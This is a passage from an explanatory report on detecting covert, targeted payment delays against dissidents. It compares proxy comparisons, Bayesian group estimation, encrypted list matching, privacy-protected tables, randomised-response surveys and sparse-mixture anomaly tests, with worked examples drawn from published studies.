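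Officials were slightly slower to answer people in opposition areas. Requests from municipalities where the president's party had won 25 percent of the vote were 4.9 percent more likely to take over 20 working days, and 13.5 percent more likely to take over 40, than requests from municipalities where it had won 75 percent. Because about a third of all answers took more than 20 days and a tenth took more than 40, these relative increases amount to only about 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points. The typical wait was about 6 percent longer, a difference of less than one working day.

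The delays were concentrated in requests about subjects that could embarrass the government, such as budgets, policing and procurement. The study found no clear delay for requests about private matters, such as how to claim a benefit. Officials therefore seem to have been avoiding scandal more than punishing opposition voters, and the study is weak evidence that they would hold up such a voter's pension. At Pemex, the state oil company, the request from the opposition municipality was 31 percent more likely to take over 40 working days, but Berliner and colleagues present this as a striking example, not a typical one.

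The presidency changed parties in 2012, so municipalities that had supported the old government were now in opposition, and the researchers could compare each one with its own past. In this comparison, the estimated effect of political alignment on missing the 20-day limit was almost five times larger than the earlier estimate. However, the comparison did not adjust for the year, so a general slowdown after 2012 could explain part of the increase.

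The researchers also dropped requests that were still unanswered when their data ended in August 2015. If officials ignored some of their opponents, the longest delays are missing from the study.

A municipality's vote share works as a proxy when the allocator delays a whole region, but it works badly when the targets are scattered, because their delays are diluted in the local average. Suppose the example programme has 250 districts with 4,000 recipients each, and the mean time to receipt varies between districts with a standard deviation of 0.5 days because some local offices are slower than others. An auditor compares ten opposition districts with the other 240. Although the ten districts contain 40,000 recipients, ordinary differences between offices limit the precision of her comparison far more than chance differences between people do. The standard error is 0.5 × √(1/10 + 1/240), or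 0.16 days, and the minimum detectable delay is 0.45 days.

That is good enough if the allocator slows every payment in the ten districts. But it might delay only 1,000 dissidents, half of whom live in those districts. They would make up 1.25 percent of recipients there and 0.05 percent elsewhere, so a 30-day delay would raise the average wait in the ten districts by only 0.36 days more than elsewhere. The auditor would probably miss that gap. She could reliably detect it only if each dissident waited about 38 extra days. If the dissidents were spread evenly, with four in each district, there would be no gap between districts however long they waited.

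Comparing each district with its own past, as in Mexico, removes the permanent differences between offices and makes smaller gaps detectable. It doesn't help when dissidents are spread evenly across districts, because every district then slows by the same amount.

Nobody has to reveal their politics, and the auditor needs little from the allocator besides dates and addresses, though she has to trust that the dates are accurate.

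### Estimating who belongs to the group

A proxy can also combine several traits into a probability that each person belongs to the group. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to test whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it for about 148 million tax returns from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods.

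The estimate uses Bayes' rule. Suppose 12 percent of taxpayers are Black, so the odds that a given taxpayer is Black are 12 to 88. If her first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, her surname three times as common, and her neighbourhood four times as common, the odds are multiplied by 24. They become about 3.3 to 1, which is a probability of 77 percent. The method assumes that the three clues are independent within each racial group. This is probably not quite true, but the estimates matched fairly well the races that people in North Carolina reported when registering to vote.

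A researcher can use such probabilities to estimate the gap between groups in two ways, and errors in the proxy bias the two estimates differently. In the following example, opposition supporters wait 5 days longer than their neighbours, and the office in neighbourhood B is a day slower for everyone.

| | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who support the opposition | 20% | 60% |
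| Supporters' wait (days) | 10 | 11 |
| Everyone else's wait (days) | 5 | 6 |
| Average wait (days) | 6 | 9 |

The auditor knows the number of recipients, the share of supporters and the average wait, but not who the supporters are. Across both neighbourhoods, supporters wait 5.4 days longer than everyone else.

She could count each person's wait partly towards the supporters and partly towards the others, according to the probabilities. The supporters' average is then (0.2 × 6 + 0.6 × 9)/0.8 = 8.25 days, and the others' is (0.8 × 6 + 0.4 × 9)/1.2 = 7 days. This weighted estimate of the gap, 1.25 days, is much too small because it mixes each supporter's wait with those of the neighbours.

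Alternatively, she could look at how the average wait changes with the share of supporters. The wait rises by 3 days as the share rises by 40 percentage points. Extending that line from 0 to 100 percent gives a slope estimate of 7.5 days, which is too large because some of the increase comes from B's slower office rather than from politics.

Elzayn and colleagues derived formulas for both errors. Let *Y* be the wait, *B* equal 1 for a supporter and 0 for anyone else, *b* be the estimated probability of being a supporter, and *D* be the true gap:

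weighted estimate = *D* − E[Cov(*Y*, *B* | *b*)] / Var(*B*)

slope estimate = *D* + E[Cov(*Y*, *b* | *B*)] / Var(*b*)

The covariance in the weighted estimate measures whether supporters wait longer than other people with the same estimated probability. The covariance in the slope estimate measures whether people in areas with more supporters wait longer, whatever their own politics. If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. In the example, the true gap is 5.42 days. The weighted estimate is too low by 1/0.24 = 4.17 days, which gives 1.25 days, and the slope estimate is too high by 0.083/0.04 = 2.08 days, which gives 7.5 days.

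The true gap can fall outside the bounds. If the office in B were a day faster than the one in A instead of a day slower, the two estimates would be 0.4 and 2.5 days, but the true gap would be 4.6. An auditor therefore needs some people whose group she knows, so that she can check the signs of the covariances. The tax researchers checked them with about 2.5 million matched voter records from North Carolina, and both were positive. Among taxpayers who did not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers, they could not confirm the sign of one covariance. The true gap for that group in North Carolina was slightly above the upper bound.

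Among all taxpayers, the estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points higher than for everyone else, or 2.9 to 4.7 times as high. Many of the audits also delayed a payment, because the IRS may hold back a refund until it finishes checking the return. Among people who claimed the credit, the estimated gap in these pre-payment audits was 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points.

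No official appears to have picked these taxpayers by race. A largely automated process that did not use race as an input selected most of the audited returns that claimed the credit. The researchers traced much of the gap to a policy of prioritizing overclaimed credits over other underpaid tax. Such a gap shows that one group fared worse, but establishing a motive requires other evidence.

The study is strong evidence that an auditor can measure a gap when the trait isn't recorded, but the method would work much less well for dissidents. Names and neighbourhoods are good clues to race in the United States, but names rarely indicate that someone has organised a strike. Dissidents are also rare. If they make up 0.1 percent of one district and 1 percent of another, the slope estimate divides the difference in average waits by 0.009, so an ordinary difference of 0.3 days between two local offices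 would look like a 33-day delay for dissidents. The weighted estimate would be close to zero even if the delay were real.

The probabilities are dangerous too, because a file of each recipient's estimated chance of being a dissident is a list of suspects. In the tax study, Treasury economists handled the steps that required names and passed anonymised results to the rest of the team. An auditor of political delay would need someone similarly trustworthy to handle the names and anonymise the results, and that person should probably not work for the allocator.

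### Matching an outside list under encryption

A union or a rights group may already know who its members are. Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. One common method scrambles each entry with two secret keys and gives the same result whichever key is applied first.

Suppose a union and a benefit office both turn Dan's identity number into 4. The union's secret key is 3, so it raises 4 to the power of 3, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder, 18. The office's secret key is 5, so it raises 18 to the power of 5, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 3. When the office starts with its own record of Dan, it turns 4 into 12, and the union turns 12 into 3. Both results are 3, which reveals a match. A person on only one list produces a number that matches nothing from the other list. Real systems use numbers so large that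 nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the scrambled numbers to the originals.

The office must not learn which of its claimants matched, because it would then have part of the union's list. *On Deploying Secure Computing* (Ion, Kreuter and colleagues) describes a version that avoids this, which Google used to measure how well advertisements worked. One party has a list of people, and the other has a list of people with a number for each person. They learn how many people are on both lists and the sum of those people's numbers, but not who those people are.

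For an audit of delay, the number to add up would be days waited. Suppose the office's records cover the five claimants from the earlier example, with waits so far of 4 days for Ana, 5 for Ben, 6 for Chloe, 8 for Dan and 40 for Eve. The union enters Dan, Eve and Farid. Farid never made a claim, so the calculation gives 2 matches and a total of 48 days, an average of 24. If the office also publishes the total for all claimants, 63 days, the union can work out by subtraction that the other three waited 5 days on average. Chloe and Eve are still waiting, so both averages are minimums.

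A single sum doesn't show whether one person with a closed bank account caused most of the delay. The two sides could repeat the calculation with a 1 for each person who has waited more than 15 days and a 0 for everyone else. The sum would then be the number of listed people who have waited that long, including those whose claims are still open.

Encryption does not reduce statistical power. With 100 correct names in the example programme, the minimum detectable delay is 0.56 days, the same as with an open list. Failed matches reduce power, so if spelling mistakes prevent a quarter of the 100 names from matching, the minimum rises to 0.65 days.

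Benefit offices have already used secure computation, though for another purpose. The SVB, which pays Dutch state pensions, wanted to find poor pensioners who were not receiving a supplement called AIO. Statistics Netherlands had estimated that about 30 percent of entitled households, some 20,000, did not receive it. The SVB didn't know the pensioners' incomes. Another agency, the UWV, did, but it had no legal basis for sharing them directly.

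TNO's *A targeted, yet privacy-friendly approach for battling poverty* (2021) explains the solution that the research institute developed with the two agencies. The SVB sent the UWV a list of people, and the UWV returned their incomes in an encrypted form that let the SVB add up each household's incomes without reading them. The agencies then exchanged further encrypted messages to compare each total with the income limit, and the SVB learned only which households were below the limit.

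TNO illustrates the comparison with an income that can only be 0 or 1. The SVB tosses a coin. On heads, it sends the encrypted income back to the UWV, and on tails it sends 1 minus the income, also encrypted. The UWV decrypts the number and returns it. The SVB knows how the coin fell, so it can work out the income, but the UWV doesn't know whether it decrypted the income or 1 minus the income.

SVB's *resultaten pilot gerichte bevordering gebruik AIO* (2023), a letter to the ministry, reports that the agency wrote to 995 households picked out by the calculation. Only 28 received the supplement as a result. Another 751 did not get it, mostly because they had savings, business profits or a foreign pension that the UWV's records did not include, and the remaining 216 never responded. Encryption protected the data but could not fill in what was missing, and in an audit of delay it would not correct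 wrong dates in the office's records.

The Dutch system was also slow and needed specialists. In an early test, it took just under 10 hours to process data on 8,000 invented people. At that speed, a million people would take about seven weeks, although matching identity numbers is a simpler calculation than comparing encrypted incomes. The pilot required a ministerial regulation, which the data protection authority reviewed, according to SVB.

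The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *Ensuring Secure and Private Data Analysis* explains that Boston employers submit encrypted payroll data so that researchers can calculate pay gaps without seeing any one company's figures. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the gap between men and women fell from 21 cents per dollar in 2023 to 12 cents in 2025. This calculation is closer to a comparison of waiting times, because it produces only a difference between two groups. But the employers already know which of their workers are women, whereas the benefit office must not learn which of its claimants are dissidents. The Dutch pilot also avoided this problem, because the SVB could show its list to the UWV.

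The results can still reveal who is on the union's list. Suppose the office suspects 50 people and wants to know which of them are listed. Instead of their true waits, it enters 1 day for the first suspect, 2 for the next, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 for everybody else. Every combination of suspects has a different sum, so if the office sees the total, it can identify all the union members among the 50. So only the union should see the total, and it could publish only whether the gap was large enough to raise an alarm.

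A dishonest union could also misuse the calculation. If it enters 19 members whose waits it already knows and one stranger, it can subtract the known waits to find the stranger's. Requiring a minimum number of matches doesn't prevent this. Alborch, De Kerdrel and colleagues propose, in *Outsourced Private Set Intersection for Pairwise Analytics*, a method that adds up the matches across many pairs of lists and reveals only the final total. Several unions could use it to count their members on several offices' lists of late payments without anyone learning the figure for a single union.

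Google's *Private Join and Compute*, the public version of its software, comes with a warning that the count and the sum may leak information, and that the method does not stop a party from entering false data. False data is the greater weakness for an audit of delay, because an allocator knows whom it has delayed and could enter 5 days for each of them. The union could detect this by asking some members to compare the office's dates for their payments with their bank statements.

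The union must trust the office to take part and enter true dates, and its members must trust the union to keep the list safe. Encryption doesn't protect the names if the police take the union's computer.

### Published tables

Statistics offices often publish delivery times by district, occupation or type of claim. These tables are free, and a reader can use them without revealing whom she is interested in. But an office can publish figures only for groups it records, so the tables more often include journalists or teachers than dissidents. Offices also have to protect individuals' privacy, and the methods they use tend to remove small groups from the tables.

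Many offices leave out any table cell that counts fewer than 10 people. Suppose a union has 500 members, with 20 in each of 25 districts, and the allocator delays payments to 8 of them in each district. The union then has 200 late payments, compared with about 3 at the programme's usual rate. But each district's table would omit the 8 late payments, and also the 12 on-time ones, because a reader could subtract 12 from 20 to recover the 8. A national row for the union would show all 200, so delays against small groups are easier to detect in tables with fewer divisions.

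Even a low threshold for group size can remove much of the data. Estonian researchers wanted to know whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time, which required both tax and education records. The rules allowed the tax office to merge the records if it removed every group of fewer than three people. Bogdanov (2015) reports that this would have left out 54 percent of master's students and 78 percent of PhD students. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how the researchers linked the records using secure computation instead.

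An office can also publish every cell with random noise added. Under differential privacy, it adds enough noise that a reader can learn very little about any one person from the result. A number called the privacy budget sets the amount of noise. With a budget of 0.5, changing one person's record makes any given result at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely. For a count, offices often draw the noise from a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of √2 divided by the budget, which is about 2.8 for a budget of 0.5.

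Suppose late payments are normally so rare that a small group should have none. Noise alone pushes the published count above 6 only 2.5 percent of the time, so a reader could treat any count above 6 as an alarm. If the allocator delays all 20 members of a group, the published count will be between 10 and 30 more than 99 percent of the time, and the reader will almost certainly notice. If it delays 3 members out of 5, the count raises an alarm only when the noise adds more than 3, which happens 11 percent of the time. The group needs 8 late payments to have an 80 percent chance of raising an alarm.

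Noise is a bigger problem when the reader searches many groups. In a table with 10,000 groups, noise alone would push about 250 counts above 6. A Bonferroni correction raises the limit to just over 24, but the group of 20 would then usually go unnoticed even if all its members were late.

The office also has to divide the budget among all the figures it publishes about the same people. If it spreads a budget of 0.5 over twelve monthly tables, the noise in each has a standard deviation of 34. A group with 20 late payments a month has 240 in a year, but the noise in the sum of the twelve tables has a standard deviation of 118. With the same budget, a single count for the whole year would have noise with a standard deviation of only 34, so an annual table is much more useful for detecting a delay that lasts all year.

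The noise distorts average waits more than counts, because one person with a very long wait can change an average a lot. The office has to limit that change, for example by recording every wait over 60 days as 60. One person can then change the group's total by up to 60 days, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 170 days. For a group of 20, the minimum detectable delay rises from 1.25 days to about 24.

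The reader must trust the office to start from true records and to choose a reasonable privacy budget. An office that wanted to hide delays could choose a budget of 0.1 and describe it as strong privacy protection. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 14, and even 20 late payments out of 20 would often look like chance.

### Asking recipients

Researchers can survey recipients about their waiting times and politics without using the office's records. Many dissidents would sensibly refuse to tell an interviewer their politics, or would lie. Stanley Warner proposed randomised response in 1965 to address this problem.

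The respondent spins a pointer that the interviewer can't see. It lands on the statement "I belong to the opposition" with probability 0.75, and otherwise on "I do not belong to the opposition". The respondent says only whether the statement is true. A "yes" could come from a dissident who got the first statement or a government supporter who got the second, and the interviewer can't tell which.

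If a share *π* of respondents belong to the opposition, the expected share of "yes" answers is 0.75*π* + 0.25(1 − *π*), or 0.25 + 0.5*π*. To estimate *π*, the researcher subtracts 0.25 from the observed share and doubles the result. If 25.5 percent answer "yes", her estimate is 1 percent.

This protects respondents well. When 1 percent of people belong to the opposition, a "yes" raises the probability that a respondent belongs to it from 1 percent to only 3 percent. But the protection makes the estimate very imprecise. If everyone answered a direct question honestly, the variance of the estimate would be 0.01 × 0.99/*n*, or 0.0099/*n*, for *n* respondents. With the pointer, it is 0.255 × 0.745/(0.25*n*), or 0.76/*n*, which is about 77 times as large. So 10,000 respondents provide only as much information as 130 honest answers to a direct question, of which one or two would come from dissidents.

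The variance is so high because dissidents are rare and nearly all the "yes" answers come from other people. For an opposition party with 30 percent support, the variance is only 4.6 times that of a direct question. A pointer that lands on the sensitive statement 90 percent of the time would reduce the variance for a 1 percent trait from 77 to 15 times that of a direct question, but a person who answered "yes" would then have an 8 percent chance of being a dissident.

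To measure a delay, the researcher also asks each person how long the payment took, which is not a sensitive question. She compares the waits of people who answered "yes" and "no", then scales up the difference to allow for the pointer. With 10,000 respondents, 100 of them dissidents, the minimum detectable delay in the example programme is 4.9 days. It would be 0.56 days if everyone answered a direct question honestly. In a programme where waits have a standard deviation of 20 days, the minimum is 49 days with the pointer and 5.6 days with honest direct answers.

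Respondents must believe that the pointer protects them and follow the instructions. If just 2 percent of them ignore it and always say "no", the expected share of "yes" answers falls from 25.5 to 24.99 percent, and the estimate no longer shows any dissidents. People who fear the government have an obvious reason to answer this way.

A list experiment doesn't require identifying any respondent as a dissident. The researcher randomly splits respondents in half, giving one half four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many of the statements are true. The difference between the two halves' average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true. If the counts have a standard deviation of about 1, the standard error with 10,000 respondents is 2 percentage points, twice the size of a 1 percent group.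 A list experiment is therefore better suited to large opposition parties than to small dissident groups.

Volunteers can also keep records of their own deliveries. Fisman, Malatinszky and Yegen (2025), in *Electoral Incentives and Government Transparency*, used requests that people filed with US agencies through the website MuckRock. MuckRock users often send the same request to many agencies at once, so the researchers could compare replies just before local elections with replies elsewhere at the same time. They concluded that the prospect of re-election affects how openly governments respond. A union could ask its members to record when they made a claim and when the money arrived.

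Using volunteers as the comparison group somewhat reduces statistical power but keeps the whole test independent of the office. If 40 members each find a non-member neighbour with a similar claim, the minimum detectable delay is 1.25 days, the same as when 20 members are compared with all other recipients.

The larger problem is that people who were paid late are more likely to volunteer, as is also the case when members let an auditor look up their payment dates. This bias would cancel out if it affected members and neighbours equally, but members who suspect the office may be especially keen to report a long wait. The union should therefore enrol both groups before their payments fall due.

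The table gives the smallest delay that each method would find with 80 percent power in the example programme, under the assumptions used above.

| Route | Group | Trust needed | Smallest delay found |
|---|---|---|---|
| District as a proxy | All 40,000 recipients in ten opposition districts | The office's dates and addresses | 0.45 days |
| District as a proxy | 500 dissidents among those 40,000, with another 500 elsewhere | The same | About 38 days |
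| Encrypted matching | 100 people on a union's list | The office to enter true dates, and the union to guard its list | 0.56 days |
| Table without cells under 10 | 8 late payments in each district | The statistics office | None, however long the delay |
| Table with noise, budget of 0.5 | 20 people in a recorded group | The statistics office, including its choice of budget | About 24 days |
| Randomised response | 100 dissidents among 10,000 respondents | Respondents to follow the pointer | 4.9 days |
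| Volunteers' own records | 40 members and 40 neighbours | Volunteers to report fast payments as well as slow ones | 1.25 days |

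## Can anomaly detection find a group that nobody has named?

Comparing districts, matching a union's list and surveying recipients all require someone to suspect a particular group first. Anomaly detection starts from the payment records alone and looks for waits that don't fit the usual pattern. It can sometimes show that a few people are waiting too long. Working out what they have in common is much harder, and statistics can't reveal it if the records don't contain it.

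Hall and Jin (2008), in *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence*, rank three tasks from easiest to hardest: telling whether any cases depart from the normal pattern, estimating how many do, and identifying which ones. An auditor may therefore have good evidence that an office is delaying some people but be unable to identify any of them.

### Too many fairly long waits

Statisticians model this problem as a sparse mixture, in which nearly all values follow the ordinary pattern and a tiny share follow another. In the simplest version, ordinary waiting times follow a bell curve, and the delayed people's times follow the same curve shifted to the right by a fixed delay. If the allocator delays 100 dissidents among a million recipients, their share is 0.0001. The auditor doesn't know this share, the length of the delay, or which payments it affects.

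If the delay is short, no single payment will look extreme, so a test called higher criticism checks whether there are more fairly long waits than chance would produce. The statistician John Tukey introduced the idea in 1976 with a story about a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5 percent level, when chance alone would produce an average of 12.5.

Tukey counted results at the 5 percent level only. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, check a whole range of levels and keep the most striking result. Suppose an auditor has ten payments from a programme like the example programme, where times normally have a mean of 5 days and a standard deviation of 2. For each payment, she calculates a p-value, the probability that an ordinary payment would take at least that long. She then sorts the p-values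 from the smallest upward and gives the *i*-th of *n* a score:

score = √*n* × (*i*/*n* − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *i*/*n* is the share of payments that took at least this long, and *p* is the share she would expect. The rest of the formula converts the difference into standard errors. The higher criticism statistic is the highest score among the smaller half of the p-values.

| Rank | Wait (days) | p-value | Share of payments this slow | Score |
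|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 | 0.0139 | 0.1 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 0.0228 | 0.2 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 0.0287 | 0.3 | 5.14 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 0.0401 | 0.4 | 5.80 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 0.2420 | 0.5 | 1.90 |

None of these payments is remarkable by itself. All arrived within 10 days, and the smallest p-value is well above 0.005, the Bonferroni limit for ten tests. But four of the ten took at least 8.5 days, when the auditor would expect only 0.4 to take that long. The highest score is 5.80, and chance would produce a score that high in only about 3 percent of samples of ten. Something probably slowed these payments, though any one of the four may have been slow for ordinary reasons.

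A single tiny p-value can also produce a high score by chance. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, therefore often recommend ignoring p-values of 1/*n* or less. They simulated samples of 1,000 ordinary cases to find the score that chance exceeds 0.1 percent of the time. It was 30.27 without this rule and 5.03 with it. (The rule is for large samples. With ten payments, it would discard the four that matter.)

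### How long must the delay be?

Higher criticism can detect delays that barely affect the average. In a simulation, Donoho and Jin drew a million ordinary values and shifted 1,000 of them by about 2 standard deviations. They repeated this 100 times, and their later paper reports that the scores with and without the shift were well separated. In the example programme, the same shift would be a 4-day delay for 1,000 dissidents. The test would not identify them. About 300 payments would take longer than 12 days, but only 67 of those would belong to dissidents, and the other 933 dissidents would be paid within 12 days.

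Donoho and Jin also give a limit, called the detection boundary, below which no test can work. Suppose there are *n* cases, and the allocator delays a share *n*^(−*β*) of them by √(2*r* ln *n*) standard deviations. A larger *β* means fewer targets, and a larger *r* means a longer delay. As the programme grows, a test can reliably detect the delay only if

*r* > *β* − 1/2, when *β* is between 1/2 and 3/4

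*r* > (1 − √(1 − *β*))², when *β* is between 3/4 and 1

For 100 targets in a million, the share is 0.0001, or a million to the power of −2/3, so *β* is 2/3 and *r* must exceed 1/6. The natural logarithm of a million is 13.8, so the delay must exceed √(2 × 1/6 × 13.8), or 2.1 standard deviations, which is 4.3 days in the example programme. For 10 targets, *β* is 5/6 and *r* must exceed 0.35, so the delay must exceed 3.1 standard deviations, or 6.2 days.

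Below the boundary, even an auditor who knew the number of dissidents and the exact length of the delay would do little better than guess. An auditor can use higher criticism to detect the delay above the boundary without knowing either. Both results describe what happens as the number of cases grows without limit, so they may not hold even with a million cases.

A delay of 4.3 days puts most of the 100 dissidents around 9.3 days, but about 16,000 ordinary payments also take longer than that. According to Donoho and Jin, the best place to look is twice as far above the mean, at 13.6 days, where dissidents make up a larger share of the payments. In a million payments, one would expect about 9 ordinary ones above 13.6 days, and 1.6 to dissidents. The number of ordinary ones varies by about 3 from month to month by chance, so nobody would notice the dissidents. In a programme of this size, a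 delay right at the boundary is still almost impossible to detect.

The table compares the boundary with the delays that two simple tests would detect 80 percent of the time. One flags any payment that takes longer than 15.6 days, which happens by chance in 5 percent of months. The other compares the overall mean with its usual value, generously assuming that the usual value never drifts.

| People delayed, out of a million | Detection boundary | Found by the single longest wait | Found by the overall mean |
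|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No minimum | 4.8 days | 5.6 days |
| 100 | 4.3 days | 6.4 days | 56 days |
| 10 | 6.2 days | 8.6 days | 560 days |

Looking at the longest waits is far better than looking at the mean for finding a group of 10 or 100 people. When there are fewer than about 32 targets in a million people, checking the single longest wait has the same detection boundary as higher criticism. An auditor who expects very few victims could use this simpler test.

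The "no minimum" for 1,000 people is misleading. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected score when the number of targets is the square root of the number of cases and *r* is 0.05. With a million cases, that means 1,000 targets and, in the example programme, a delay of 2.4 days. The expected score was 1.64, below the 2.29 that chance would typically produce. Even with ten billion cases, the expected score was 2.29, still below the chance level of 2.50.

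Allocators may also delay some people longer than others. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2018) extends the boundary to unequal delays and to many patterns other than the bell curve. When ordinary times follow a bell curve, the longest delays largely determine whether a test can detect anything.

### Why real delivery times break the test

The p-values are correct only if the auditor knows the ordinary distribution of delivery times. Baseline drift alone can make them wrong. If the example programme's mean rises from 5 to 5.3 days in a slow month, about 198,000 payments take longer than 7 days, instead of the 159,000 the auditor expects. The score at that level is above 100, so she would raise an alarm even though the allocator treated everybody alike.

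The auditor can avoid this by measuring each wait against the same month's mean and standard deviation. Donoho and Jin do something similar with genetic data. But a long tail of waits distorts both figures. In the earlier example, closed bank accounts raised the standard deviation to 12.5 days, so a dissident's 35-day wait is only 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If the auditor instead learns the normal pattern from earlier months, and the allocator was already delaying dissidents then, she will treat their waits as normal.

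Long tails also make higher criticism a poor choice, because it counts every case beyond a cutoff. Arias-Castro and Ying (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, studied tails that shrink slowly, so that very long waits remain fairly common. They found that with such tails, a scan statistic, which counts cases within an interval, could detect everything that was detectable, but higher criticism could not.

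Suppose that 14 percent of payments take more than 30 days and that this share falls to a quarter each time the wait doubles. In a million payments, 35,000 would take more than 60 days. Adding 500 dissidents with waits of 60 to 70 days would raise that count by 2.7 standard errors. But only about 9,300 ordinary payments fall between 60 and 70 days, so the dissidents would raise the count in that interval by 5.2 standard errors. The auditor has to search many intervals, so she needs a stricter threshold than for a single test, but 5.2 standard errors would usually exceed it. An allocator could defeat this search by varying the delays so that the dissidents' waits don't cluster. Both calculations also assume that the auditor knows the ordinary pattern of waits. As Arias-Castro and Ying point out, researchers have paid much less attention to cases in which the ordinary pattern is unknown.

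Higher criticism also normally assumes payments are independent, but a bank failure can delay thousands of payments together. Hall and Jin show that under strong dependence, the statistic behaves as if each block of related cases were a single case. If a million payments moved in batches of 1,000 with nearly the same delay, the auditor would have roughly 1,000 independent observations. The number of targets would have to grow in proportion to batch size for the group to remain as easy to detect.

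An auditor who knows about the batches can use them to detect selective delay. Hall and Jin found that comparing neighbouring values can work better than higher criticism when those values depend strongly on each other. *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009) likewise shows how to exploit known dependence. If a whole batch is ten days late, a dissident's payment that is sixteen days late still stands out from the rest. Subtracting the batch's median wait from each payment's wait would remove the shared delay and most of the baseline drift.

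When benefits are paid monthly, the auditor can observe the same person repeatedly. *The Impossibility Region for Detecting Sparse Mixtures using the Higher Criticism* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2021) shows that combining *k* independent observations of each case divides the required *r* by *k*. The smallest detectable delay is proportional to the square root of *r*, so with twelve monthly payments it falls from 4.3 days to 1.2 for 100 targets. But combining a year of payments makes the customers of a slow bank stand out just as much as the dissidents.

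### Delays that last only a few days

An office might hold up union members' payments for a week before a strike and then return to normal. *Detecting rare and weak deviations of non-proportional hazard in survival analysis* (Galili, Kipnis and Yakhini, 2023) adapts higher criticism to find differences like this between two groups. The auditor needs to know who belongs to the union, but not when the delay happened.

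The test divides time into intervals and calculates a p-value for each. Suppose that 100 people are waiting on a given day, 10 of them union members, and the office pays 30 people. If it treats everyone alike, it will pay 3 members on average, and the probability that it pays none is 2.3 percent. That probability is the day's p-value if no members are paid. The auditor calculates a p-value for every day and applies higher criticism to the full set. Like the log-rank test, this test can include pending cases.

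But the log-rank test adds up the differences over the whole period, so it can miss a few bad days among many ordinary ones. In the model that Galili and colleagues analysed, the test fails when weak differences affect fewer than roughly the square root of the number of intervals, for example fewer than 10 days out of 100. Higher criticism can still detect some of these differences if they are strong enough.

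They also applied both tests to the survival of 3,069 breast cancer patients, dividing the patients into two groups by the activity of one gene at a time, for 8,702 genes. For the gene CLCF1, higher criticism gave a p-value of 0.0002 and the log-rank test gave 0.30. This shows how much the two tests can disagree, but it is weak evidence that CLCF1 is linked to survival, because we would expect one or two p-values that small by chance among 8,702 genes.

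### Searching every combination of traits

An auditor can use a subset scan to search for a subgroup with too many late payments. The scan searches combinations of recorded traits, such as nurses aged 30 to 49 in two particular districts, for the subgroup that departs most from expectation. It works only if the targets share traits that the office records.

The number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (Menghani, McFowland and Neill, 2023) defines a subgroup by choosing at least one value of each attribute. An attribute with six values allows 63 choices (2⁶ − 1), so five such attributes allow 63⁵, or about a billion, subgroups. A computer that scored a million subgroups a second could check them all in about 17 minutes, but with ten such attributes it would need about 31,000 years.

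Their paper describes a method called Bias Scan, which avoids checking every subgroup. Applied to late payments, it first needs each person's expected probability of being paid late, which the auditor could estimate from similar claims. The score then compares two explanations of what happened in a subgroup. One is that the expected probabilities are right. The other is that the odds of late payment for everyone in the subgroup are *q* times what they should be, where the odds are the probability of being late divided by the probability of being on time. The score is

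*F* = (number late) × ln *q* − sum of ln(1 − *p* + *qp*)

where *p* is each person's expected probability of being late, and the method chooses the *q* that makes *F* largest. Suppose everyone has a 10 percent chance of late payment. In a subgroup of 20 with 8 late payments, the best *q* is 6 and the score is 6.2. In a subgroup of 2,000 with 250 late payments, the best *q* is only 1.29, but the score is 6.5. A small excess in a large group can therefore count for as much as a large excess in a small one.

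The search starts from a random subgroup and improves it one attribute at a time. For district, it holds the other attributes fixed and finds the highest-scoring set of districts. It can sort the six districts so that the best set is always the first one, the first two, or so on down the list, which leaves 6 sets to check instead of 63. It then does the same for age, occupation and the other attributes, and continues until no change raises the score. The result may be the best only among similar subgroups, so the search restarts from many random subgroups and keeps the highest-scoring result.

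When a search covers a billion subgroups, the highest-scoring one will look suspicious even if nobody is delaying anyone. The auditor therefore creates, say, 999 artificial datasets in which late payments follow the expected probabilities, and runs the whole search on each. If at most 49 of them produce a highest score that matches or exceeds the real one, the result is significant at the 5 percent level.

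This correction reduces statistical power less than one might expect. A Bonferroni correction for a billion tests would raise the limit from 1.96 to about 6.6 standard errors. For a subgroup of 20 people in the example programme, the minimum detectable delay would rise from 1.25 to 3.3 days. Many subgroups overlap, so the simulated limit should be lower than the Bonferroni limit. If an office delays everyone in a recorded subgroup by a month, a scan should therefore find the subgroup easily, even if it has only 20 people.

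Dilution is a bigger problem, because dissidents rarely make up a whole subgroup. Suppose the best description of eight dissidents is "teachers aged 40 to 49 in district 7", and 400 people fit it. If the allocator delays the eight by 30 days each, the subgroup's average wait rises by 0.6 days, or 6 standard errors. An auditor who already suspected these teachers would almost certainly detect the delay, but one who searched a billion subgroups would probably miss it.

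*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2023) presents a related method called Conditional Bias Scan, which compares subgroups of a known group with matching subgroups outside it. An auditor could use it to check whether an office delays women in an opposition party more than similar women outside the party. The auditor needs to know who belongs to the party, but doesn't need to know which members the office is targeting.

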